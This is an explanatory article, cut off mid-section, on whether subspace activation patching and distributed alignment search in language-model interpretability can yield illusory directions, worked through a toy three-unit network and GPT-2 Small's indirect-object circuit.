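# Subspace Activation Patching Illusions and Dormant Pathways

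## What patching a subspace is meant to show

Subspace activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained neural networks. A researcher runs a network on one input, overwrites a small part of its internal state with the values that another input produced, and watches the output. If the output changes as though one concept had replaced another, the researcher may conclude that the network keeps that concept in the overwritten part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described cases where this conclusion seems wrong because the output changes as predicted, but through a pathway that the network does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the leading method of searching for such parts, replied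 in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that such effects should be common but rejected the label, arguing that the effects simply reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, like most language models since. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes for one input at a particular layer, component and token position.

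Interpretability researchers mostly describe transformers in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running sum that starts as the token's own vector and to which every component adds its output. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the family, the stream is 768 numbers wide. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, writes one layer as two additions:

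x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The first line describes the attention heads. Each head in a layer takes information from the stream at one token position and adds it to the stream at another, in parallel with the other heads. The second line describes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. A matrix W_in, the up-projection, turns the stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, or 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small. A nonlinear function then acts on each of those numbers separately. A second matrix W_out, the down-projection, turns the result back into 768 numbers, and the layer adds these to the stream. The 3,072 numbers in the middle affect the output only through W_out.

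Components only add to the residual stream, so what a head writes there persists until a later component cancels it. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 7 wrote directly from the stream. The MLP in layer 8 receives the same information, whether or not it uses it, and much of the dispute is about MLP layers in this position.

Elhage and colleagues also inferred from the additive structure that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason to expect the 317th entry of a stream vector to mean something by itself. If the stream has meaningful parts, they may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

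### Copying a whole activation

Makelov and colleagues explain the basic patching procedure with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which component supplies the city, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the *source input*, and stores the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, the *base input*, but replaces that component's activation with the stored one and lets the rest of the run proceed as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

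This is *whole-state patching*, because it replaces the complete activation at the site. Some papers call the same operation an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating that term and "activation patching" as synonyms. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to prompts containing computer code, lists the choice of prompts, the size of the patched piece and the measure of behaviour among the things that can alter what a patch appears to show.

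Even a clean result at this level is coarse, because the head that supplies "Paris" may also handle several other properties of the prompt, and copying its whole activation copies all of them. Researchers would like to find the part of the activation that encodes only the city. The usual guess about its form is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network encodes a feature as a direction in activation space, or as a subspace spanned by a few directions. A yes-or-no feature would need only one direction, with "yes" inputs landing further along it than "no" inputs.

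Searching over directions is much harder than searching over components. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and a researcher can patch their components one by one. Directions form a continuum, so if the meaningful ones need not line up with individual neurons, there is no finite list of candidates to test.

### Copying one direction

*Subspace patching* replaces only the activation's projection on a chosen subspace and leaves the rest as it was in the base run. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the rule is

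act_patched = act_base + (v·act_source − v·act_base) v

Here v·act is the dot product, which measures how far an activation extends along v. The bracketed term is how much further the source extends along v than the base does, and the rule moves the base activation along v by that amount.

In an example with two-entry activations, the base activation is (1, 2), the source activation is (4, 1), and v = (0.6, 0.8). The source's component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 and the base's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so patching adds 1 × v to the base. The patched activation is (1, 2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 2.8). It now matches the source along v and still matches the base along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), where both have a component of −0.4.

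The second entry of the patched vector is 2.8, which is higher than both the base's 2 and the source's 1. Whole-state patching always installs a vector that the network computed at that site for some input, but patching along a direction generally installs a hybrid of the base and source vectors, and the hybrid's entries can lie outside the range between the corresponding base and source entries.

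### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method for finding v that is at the centre of the dispute. DAS grew out of *causal abstraction*, a theory of when an algorithm counts as a correct simplified description of a network. Roughly, the researcher matches each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network, and the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part. Agreement on ordinary inputs isn't enough, since many different algorithms can produce the same answers there.

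A toy network from the same paper shows why directions matter here. Its task is logical conjunction: given p and q, each 0 or 1, it must answer "true" only when both are 1. The network has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

Suppose a small network computes "p and q" with two hidden units, h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q (the weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees), and answers "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The candidate algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. To test whether h1 plays the part of the first variable, we can use p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Copying the first variable from source to base changes the algorithm's answer to "true". Copying h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still answers "false".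 On this evidence, the algorithm is the wrong description of the network.

If we instead copy along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the base has component 0 and the source has component 1, the patched state is (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates sum to 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The hidden units do encode p, and the test on h1 failed only because p lies along a direction 20 degrees from the h1 axis.

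In that example one can read the angle off the weights, but in a real network DAS has to find it by training. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether interpretability methods give unique answers, classifies DAS as a "what-then-where" strategy, in which the researcher first decides what to look for and then searches for its location. The procedure is as follows.

1. Write down a causal model, meaning the hypothesised algorithm with its intermediate variables.
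2. Choose a site in the network and a number of dimensions for each variable.
3. Assemble training examples. Each consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of variable to swap, and the answer that the causal model gives after the swap.
4. Start from some rotation of the activation space. For every example, rotate the base and source activations, copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
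5. Measure how far the network's answer lies from the causal model's answer (Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities) and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to shrink the gap.

Training changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights frozen. When a variable gets a single dimension, step 4 is exactly the patching rule given above, with v as one axis of the learned rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) likewise describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that no variable accounts for. Researchers originally chose the number of dimensions in step 2 by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, learns this number during training and applies the resulting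 method to Alpaca, a larger language model.

The loss in step 5 depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a rotation that produces that answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Researchers then report *interchange accuracy* (often IIA, for interchange intervention accuracy), the share of patched runs in which the network's answer matches the causal model's. Wu and colleagues interpret a score of 100% to mean that the causal model faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Below 100%, they take a higher score to justify more confidence in reasoning about the causal model as a stand-in for the network.

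### What DAS found in 2023

The main test in the 2023 paper was a task from cognitive psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects in two pairs, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly. They then asked whether it works as one would expect a person to, by first computing whether each pair matches and then comparing the two results.

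DAS located the two verdicts in the first layer. With 16 neurons in the layer and eight dimensions for each verdict, interchange accuracy reached 1.00, and even one dimension each gave 0.88. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-aligned arrangement closest to a learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, the DAS scores were near 0.50, about chance level. These scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated, but that alone can't explain the gap between DAS and the neuron-based searches. Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for the first pair's verdict merely stored which objects were in the pair, and found no trace of the first object's identity (about 0.51). They concluded that the network represents the relation itself.

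Two other results in the paper are more directly relevant to later work. The first concerns BERT, a language model from Google, which the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS again found a perfect alignment, this time with a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace for that variable split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each holding the identity of one word. What had looked like a representation of the relation between the words was, in the paper's phrase, a "data structure" that stored both words. The alignment had scored 100% even though the first interpretation of the subspace was mistaken, and it took a further experiment to discover the mistake.

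As a control, the researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The search did not improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but accuracy began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues took this control as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The result is also a reason for caution, because with enough dimensions the search found ways to influence the output of a network that had learned nothing, and the hidden layers of language models have a great many dimensions.

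### Directions that a matrix ignores

Two terms from linear algebra help explain why spare dimensions should matter. If W_out adds two numbers, the activations (3, 1), (5, −1) and (0, 4) all give 4. Moving an activation along the direction (1, −1) raises one entry by as much as it lowers the other, so the output doesn't change. The *nullspace* of a matrix is the set of all directions that the matrix maps to zero, such as (1, −1) here. The *rowspace* is the set of directions at right angles to the nullspace, which here is the line through (1, 1). Every activation is the sum of a rowspace part and a nullspace part, and only the rowspace part affects the output. For example, (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), and its output of 4 comes entirely from 2 × (1, 1).

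In GPT-2 Small, W_out maps the 3,072-dimensional hidden activation of an MLP layer to the 768-dimensional residual stream. Its nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space. The activation may vary along those dimensions in ways that closely track features of the input, such as which name came first in a sentence, but none of that variation reaches the residual stream.

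A patch along v must meet two conditions to change the output. The base and source activations must have different components along v, since otherwise the patch leaves the activation unchanged. And v must have a nonzero component in the rowspace of the map that follows, or the change has no effect downstream. A direction the network uses to represent a variable meets both conditions. But Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can also meet both by being the sum of a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and an unrelated *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies.

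### The inference in dispute

DAS and similar methods invite the inference that if patching a subspace makes the network behave as the causal model predicts, then that subspace carries the causal model's variable in the network's unpatched computation.

Makelov and colleagues observe that, for patching to be a good way of attributing features to subspaces, a patch should work "if and only if" the subspace faithfully represents the concept. They find it plausible that overwriting a direction that carries a task-relevant feature should usually change the answer. It may not if the network holds a second copy of the feature elsewhere or a backup component compensates. They dispute the inference from a working patch to a faithful representation.

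To control a model's output, it is enough to find a direction that works when patched, by whatever route. Explaining how the model produces its answers on ordinary inputs also requires the contested claim, that the model itself uses that direction on those inputs. Subspace patching was appealing because it seemed to provide both control and explanation in a single experiment. The first paper argues that a patch can control the output without explaining how the model normally produces it.

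Wu and colleagues defend a slightly different version of the inference from the one their opponents attack. They argue that the definition of "illusion" is faulty because it also applies to directions that everyone accepts as genuine. They also argue that a pathway that is active only under patching is still part of the network's causal structure and worth discovering. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as the network's own computation, which patching experiments alone cannot settle.

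### Chronology

The DAS paper appeared in March 2023. Later that year, Lange, Makelov and Nanda posted an early version of their argument on LessWrong, and the full paper followed in November. The reply came out in January 2024. A shorter version of the November paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. It added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

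The two camps overlapped. The November paper thanks Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, for challenging its framing and helping to write parts of it, and the conference version lists him as a co-author. He is also an author of the reply, which thanks Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on an earlier draft.

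## A three-unit network in which the wrong direction works

The smallest network in the dispute has one input, three hidden units, one output and no nonlinearity, so a reader can follow every step by hand. Makelov and colleagues gave it these weights:

h = x · (1, 0, 1)

y = (0, 2, 1) · h = 2h2 + h3

An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output 2 × 0 + x = x, so the network copies its input. Unit 3 appears to produce the whole output, since it receives x and passes it on. Unit 1 also receives x, but its outgoing weight is 0. Unit 2 has the largest outgoing weight, but its value is 0 on every input.

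With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should if unit 3 stores the input. Patching instead along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, also changes the output to 5. The source's component along v is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so patching adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base hidden state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

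The second patch leaves unit 3 at its base value of 1, yet the output is the same. More generally, patching along v from any x' into any x gives the state ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x), whose output is always x'. Both directions therefore have 100% interchange accuracy over all possible pairs of inputs, so collecting more pairs would not help to tell them apart.

Patching along a unit vector (a, b, c) gives the output x + (x' − x)(a + c)(2b + c), which equals x' whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1. Many directions satisfy this condition, and they form a continuous curve that passes through both unit 3 and v. Distributed alignment search could stop anywhere on this curve, because its loss depends only on the final answer and is therefore the same at every point.

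### Disconnected and dormant subspaces

Makelov and colleagues formally define what units 1 and 2 are. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x. Let M(x; U←u) be its output after setting the activation's projection onto a subspace U to u and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

- U is *causally disconnected* if M(x; U←u) = M(x) for every value u.
- U is *dormant* if M(x; U←u) ≈ M(x) with high probability when u comes from another input in the data, but some other value of u changes the output substantially.

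Unit 1 is disconnected because changing its value never affects the output. Unit 2 is dormant. Its value is 0 for both the base and the source, so copying it across does nothing, but setting it to 2 would raise the output by 4. Someone who only patched unit 2 with values from normal inputs would mistake it for a disconnected unit. Whether a direction is dormant also depends on the set of inputs, so a direction may be dormant on the sentences of one task and active on other text.

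To see why the sum of two such directions works, let d be a disconnected direction and r a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Let v = (d + r)/√2, and let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. Since r has nearly the same value on both inputs, r·Δ ≈ 0, and the difference between source and base along v is

v·Δ = (d·Δ + r·Δ)/√2 ≈ (d·Δ)/√2

The patch adds this amount of v to the base:

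(v·Δ) v ≈ ½ (d·Δ)(d + r)

The part along d has no effect on the rest of the network. The other part, ½(d·Δ) r, moves the activation along the dormant direction, which no normal input does. Patching along d or r alone would not have this effect, because each direction meets only one of the two conditions that a working patch needs.

Patching along v works because the patching rule uses v twice, first to measure how far apart the source and base are, and then to set the direction in which the activation moves. Makelov and colleagues call v an illusory direction. Its disconnected half makes the source and base differ along v, and moving the activation by that difference changes the output through the dormant half.

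Unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 2 because of the factor of ½. In the example d·Δ = 4, so the patch moves unit 2 by 2, and the weight doubles this to the required 4. With a weight of 1, the patched output would be 3, halfway to the target. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, the early LessWrong version of the argument, uses a similar network and says only that the 2 is "for technical reasons".

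Equal weights on d and r also turn out to be the best choice. Suppose v = d cos α + r sin α, which has length 1 for any angle α. The same calculation gives a movement along r of

(d·Δ) cos α sin α = ½ (d·Δ) sin 2α

which is largest at α = 45°, where the cosine and sine are both 1/√2. Leaning towards d makes v pick up more of the difference but puts less of it into r, and leaning towards r does the reverse. The loss from a moderate tilt is small: at α = 30°, unit 2 moves by 1.73 instead of 2, and the output is 4.46 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues prove the result for the average movement over pairs of prompts, assuming that r is exactly constant on the data. It gives them something to look for in a real model, since a search that rewards strong effects should settle on directions that are about half disconnected and half dormant.

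Subspaces of more than one dimension can show the same effect. Any number of directions along which source and base hardly differ can be added to v, and they will contribute almost nothing to the patch. But the effect disappears if the subspace contains both d and r. Copying units 1 and 2 together gives the state (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, the same as before the patch. The LessWrong post reports that the effect also disappears in GPT-2 when the patch covers the plane spanned by the two halves.

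### Splitting the direction in two

If this is how a patch works, removing the disconnected part of the direction should break it. That is the check Makelov and colleagues propose. For the hidden activations of an MLP layer, the nullspace of the down-projection W_out is certain to be disconnected, so they write

v = v_null + v_row

where v_null is the part of v in the nullspace and v_row the part in the rowspace. They then patch along v_row alone. If v_row is dormant, the effect should vanish, or nearly vanish, since in a trained network v_row will be only approximately constant. If the effect survives, they count that as evidence against an illusion. As a second comparison they look at how widely the activations spread along each part. In an illusory direction, the concept should separate the inputs along v_null much more than along v_row.

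In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues base a hypothesis about pretrained transformers on this check. They predict that patching along certain directions in some MLP layers strongly shifts the answer, and that the shift shrinks considerably when only the rowspace part of the direction is kept.

Wu and colleagues tried the check on the three-unit network, and on unit 3 rather than on the illusory direction. Here the weights (0, 2, 1) play the part of W_out. The rowspace is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the nullspace is the plane at right angles to it, which contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2). Unit 3 is not on the line, so it has a part in each:

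(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The source and base differ by 0.8 along the second vector, the rowspace part. Patching adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) and raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas the full patch raised it to 5. Unit 3 keeps only 20% of its effect, so by this calculation the check rejects the direction that its proponents presented as faithful.

### Redoing the sum for other directions

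The reply's calculation stops at unit 3, and the table below extends it to other directions. Of the check's results, only the 1.8 in the first row comes from either paper. Every row uses a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The last two columns give the output after patching only the rowspace part, first at its original length, as Wu and colleagues did, and then stretched to length 1.

| Direction | Patched state | Output | Rowspace part, own length | Rowspace part, length 1 |
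|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3: (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory direction: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Line of normal states: (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Unit 2: (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 4.2 | 5 |

The rowspace part of the illusory direction, left at its own length, keeps 40% of the effect, twice as much as unit 3. So the check rejects a good direction and also ranks the illusory one above it.

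But the 20% and 40% mostly result from step size. The patching rule assumes a vector of length 1. A shorter vector moves the activation only part of the way from base to source, by a fraction equal to the vector's squared length. For (0, 0.4, 0.2), that fraction is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which matches the 20% in the reply. For the illusory direction, it is 0.4.

Makelov and colleagues describe their check as patching along the subspace *spanned by* the rowspace part. This subspace is a line, and replacing the activation's projection onto it means using a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts, which fits that wording. However, in a separate experiment on editing facts, the original paper's formula does not rescale the rowspace part.

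Rescaling preserves unit 3's entire effect, contrary to the prediction in the same footnote that it would make unit 3 look even worse. The rescaled patch adds 0.8 × (0, 2, 1), so the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The prediction may come from a shortcut formula in the reply, which gives the lost effect as (Δ·v_null) times the output weight along v_row. Lengthening both vectors raises that product from 3.2 to 8, but the formula holds only when the two parts add up to v, which they no longer do after rescaling.

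After this correction, unit 3 keeps 100%, but so do the illusory direction and unit 2, whose own patch does nothing. The check therefore still fails. The output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, so the rowspace part of every vector lies on the same line, and scaling it to length 1 always gives the same patch. That patch has the same effect on the output as copying the whole hidden state, so it measures whether the layer matters but gives no information about the direction under test.

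The second comparison, of spreads, works no better here. The two inputs are 3.58 apart along unit 3's nullspace part (at length 1) and 1.79 apart along its rowspace part. For the illusory direction, the separations are 2.19 and 1.79. By this comparison, unit 3 would look more suspicious than the illusory direction.

### Why a layer with a larger rowspace is different

The check assumes that the rowspace part of an illusory direction is dormant, which is impossible in the three-unit network. The output is proportional to the component of the hidden state along (0, 2, 1), and it varies with x. A network with a single, non-constant output can't have a dormant direction in its rowspace. Unit 2 is dormant, but its direction isn't in the rowspace because it isn't parallel to (0, 2, 1).

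This problem goes away if the layer writes 2h2 and h3 to two separate places and a later component adds them. The network still copies its input, but the layer's output matrix now has two rows, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its rowspace is the plane of units 2 and 3, and its nullspace is unit 1. The rowspace part of the illusory direction is now unit 2 alone, which is 0 for both source and base, so patching it leaves the output at 1. Unit 3 lies entirely in the rowspace and keeps its full effect. The check therefore gives 0% for the illusory direction and 100% for unit 3, and the length of the vectors no longer affects the result.

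The matrix W_out in GPT-2 Small writes to 768 dimensions rather than one or two, so some directions can vary with the concept on normal inputs while others stay constant. The check can distinguish them.

The length of the patching direction still matters in such a layer. Suppose, as a favourable case, that the source and base activations differ exactly along v and that half of v's squared length lies in the nullspace. Patching along the rescaled rowspace part then produces the same layer output as patching along v. Without rescaling, the rowspace part would produce only half the change. The reply's complaint that the check penalises good directions merely for having a nullspace part is therefore correct for the version that Wu and colleagues calculated, but not for the rescaled version in this case.

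Real directions will rarely match the difference between two activations this closely, so a partial loss of effect will be hard to interpret. A near-total loss is more informative because it means that the source and base hardly differ along the only part of v that the layer passes on.

### Normal activations and the nullspace

Wu and colleagues use unit 3 to make a more general point about geometry, which survives the trouble with lengths. With v split into its two parts, the change that a patch makes to the layer's output is

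(Δ·v_null) W_out v_row + (Δ·v_row) W_out v_row

They call the first term the illusion effect. It is the effect on the output of variation along directions that the output matrix maps to zero. If v has a component in the rowspace, this term is zero only when the difference between source and base is orthogonal to v_null.

Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect that. The states a network can produce form what they call a data-induced submanifold, which in this example is the line through (1, 0, 1). The earlier layers determine where that line runs and the later layers determine the nullspace, so nothing forces the two to be at right angles, and in general they won't be. A method that looks for directions along which a network's states vary will therefore keep returning ones with a component in the nullspace. A single neuron's direction can also have such a component, as unit 3's does, so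 the effect isn't peculiar to learned directions. For these reasons, they expect such cases to be common and refuse to call them illusions.

The third row of the table is the best example for their argument, though they don't use it. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 produces the state (5, 0, 5), which is exactly what the network computes on the source input, so nobody could call the patch unnatural. Yet 90% of the direction's squared length lies in the nullspace. A large nullspace component is therefore not evidence that a patch is faulty.

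The two sides differ over the rowspace part. Makelov and colleagues suspect a direction when its rowspace part is flat on normal inputs, because the whole effect then depends on variation that the layer discards. The geometric argument shows that nullspace parts are ordinary, but it gives no reason to think that flat rowspace parts are ordinary in directions a network uses. The three-unit network cannot settle that point, because any flat rowspace part in it is zero.

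The illusory patch and the patch to unit 3 both produce states that no input produces, so that is not a reason to reject only the illusory patch. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1) and patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), but units 1 and 3 are always equal in a normal run.

### Two copies of the input

An appendix to the reply offers a different reading of the network, in which the illusory direction is a genuine store of the input. Leave unit 3 alone and rotate the plane of units 1 and 2 by 45 degrees, so that v becomes the first axis. On input x, the three new coordinates are x/√2, −x/√2 and x, with outgoing weights √2, √2 and 1. The output is then

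x − x + x

Patching along v replaces the first x and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 replaces the last x and gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. In this reading, the network copies its input in two ways, the first two terms cancel on every normal input, and each patch replaces a real copy.

Wu and colleagues connect this to a general limit of causal abstraction. The theory can establish that a network and an algorithm behave alike under a given set of interventions, but not that they have the same structure, and several algorithms may meet this standard. Further interventions can narrow the choice. For instance, patching unit 2 leaves the output at 1, whereas patching the second rotated coordinate gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. Replacing the first and last terms together gives 5 − 1 + 5 = 9, whereas a network with a single store of the input would output 5. But Wu and colleagues expect that in a sufficiently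 complex model, several fully correct descriptions would remain no matter how many interventions one tried, especially if the descriptions are simple.

### A rotation that swaps the roles

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded something stronger in their own appendix. They rotate all three units at once, onto these axes:

| New axis | Value on input x | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 |
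| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 |

The first axis is the illusory direction, and it now does what unit 3 did. It receives the input scaled by 0.71 and passes it on scaled back up by 1.41. The second axis is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect. The third is dormant.

Unit 3 equals −0.82 times the second axis, which is disconnected, plus 0.58 times the third, which is dormant, so it meets the definition of an illusory direction, though with unequal weights. The rotation only makes this easier to see, because the two axes are disconnected and dormant, respectively, in any coordinates. Within this network, the definition therefore fits unit 3 as well as it fits v.

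The original paper accepts this in a footnote, which calls the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions artificial in this example and useful only for exposition. The LessWrong post goes further and grants that calling the effect an illusion "may be considered a judgment call". According to the post, the grounds for preferring the supposedly correct unit come from outside the example, from beliefs about which parts of a model are meaningful units.

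They answer that in a transformer the three units would not belong to the same component. Units 1 and 2, the supposedly spurious ones, stand for directions among the neurons of an MLP layer, while unit 3, the correct one, stands for a signal that attention heads write to the residual stream and that bypasses the MLP layer. Redrawing the network this way makes the case against v much stronger. The layer's output weights are (0, 2), so the rowspace part of v is unit 2. Patching that part has no effect, and neither does copying the layer's whole state. The rotation that made v look correct is also ruled out, because it would have to mix the layer's neurons with a signal that belongs to another component.

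To justify these boundaries, Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work in which attention heads matter most for tasks that rearrange text from the prompt, while MLP layers matter more for recalling facts and common word pairs. They infer that explanations which mix the two will be less simple and less principled. They also note that if one grouped the MLP layer and the relevant attention heads into a single component, patching along v would no longer push that component's output outside its normal range. This would remove one of their main reasons for finding the direction strange.

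## Name position in GPT-2 Small: one direction that fails the tests and one that passes

In the three-unit network, the case against the illusory direction depended on a belief about which parts of a model count as separate components. In a real transformer, that belief is better supported if researchers already know what the components do. Makelov and colleagues therefore chose a task for which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already mapped GPT-2 Small's *circuit*, the set of components that carries out the task.

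### The task and its circuit

The model's prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The prompt introduces two names and then repeats one. The repeated name, John, is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is its indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*.

Like most work on this task, the paper by Wang and colleagues measures performance by the *logit difference*. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between their tokens. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

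One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Two groups of heads matter for the dispute, and both work at the last token of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. (In the usual notation, head 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8. Counting starts at zero, so layer 8 is the ninth of twelve.)

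- The *S-Inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) collect information about the repeated name and write it to the residual stream.
- The *Name Mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) read that information, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

An attention head compares a *query* computed at the current token with a *key* at each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match the query best. The S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' queries so that they match the repeated name's key less well. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same arrangement of inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family.

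The S-Inhibition heads could mark John in two ways. They could write something like "avoid John", or something like "avoid whichever name came first". Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching the output of all four heads from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal alone, and this patch moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the token signal moved it to 1.77, and reversing both moved it to −3.16. The model uses both signals, but position has more than twice the effect. A simple sum fits all the combinations they tried with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

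logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here each signal counts as 1 when it is the original and −1 when it is reversed.

The position signal is a good target for a subspace search because it has only two values, so a single direction could hold it. The effect of patching it is also easy to predict. For example, the base input could be "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source could be the same text with "Mary and John" in place of "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". In the base run, the signal marks the first name as the one to avoid. A successful patch replaces this with the source's signal, which marks the second name, so the Name Movers should copy John instead of Mary and the model should give the wrong answer.

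### The layer in between

The layer 8 MLP comes after the last S-Inhibition heads and before the first Name Movers, so it receives the position signal, but the signal can also bypass it through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expected an illusory direction in this arrangement, provided that the MLP does not itself contribute to the signal.

The original circuit study only partly supports that condition. Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP layer separately by replacing its output with an average, and only the first layer's MLP mattered much. But when they knocked out all the later MLPs together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so these layers do matter as a group. They concentrated on attention heads and left the role of the MLPs for later work.

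Knockouts in this circuit can also make a component seem dispensable when it normally contributes a lot to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in layers 9 to 11 compensated. Makelov and colleagues needed to show only that the MLP does not pass on the position of the names, not that it is useless, and their experiments test this narrower claim directly.

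### Measuring what a patch does

Their main measure is the *fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A patch with no effect has an FLDD of 0%. At 100% the model gives the two names equal probability, and above 100% it gives the subject's name a higher probability. A negative FLDD means that the patch raised the odds of the right name. On the test sentences the average logit difference is about 3.3, which is odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. An FLDD of 50% would reduce the odds on a typical sentence to about 5 to 1.

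They also report interchange accuracy, but the two versions of their paper define it differently. In the preprint, it is the share of patches after which the model predicts the subject. In the conference version, it is the share that reverse the order of the two names' logits. The two measures can differ when a third word has the highest logit. GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the other name in about 99% of the test sentences, but above every other word in only about 91%. Both versions print the same percentages, so one of the definitions presumably doesn't match the code. The gaps discussed below are too large to depend on which definition was used.

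### Two trained directions and one computed from the heads

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find two directions in layer 8, both at the last token. The *MLP direction* is in the space of the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations, and the *residual direction* is in the 768-dimensional residual stream at the layer's output.

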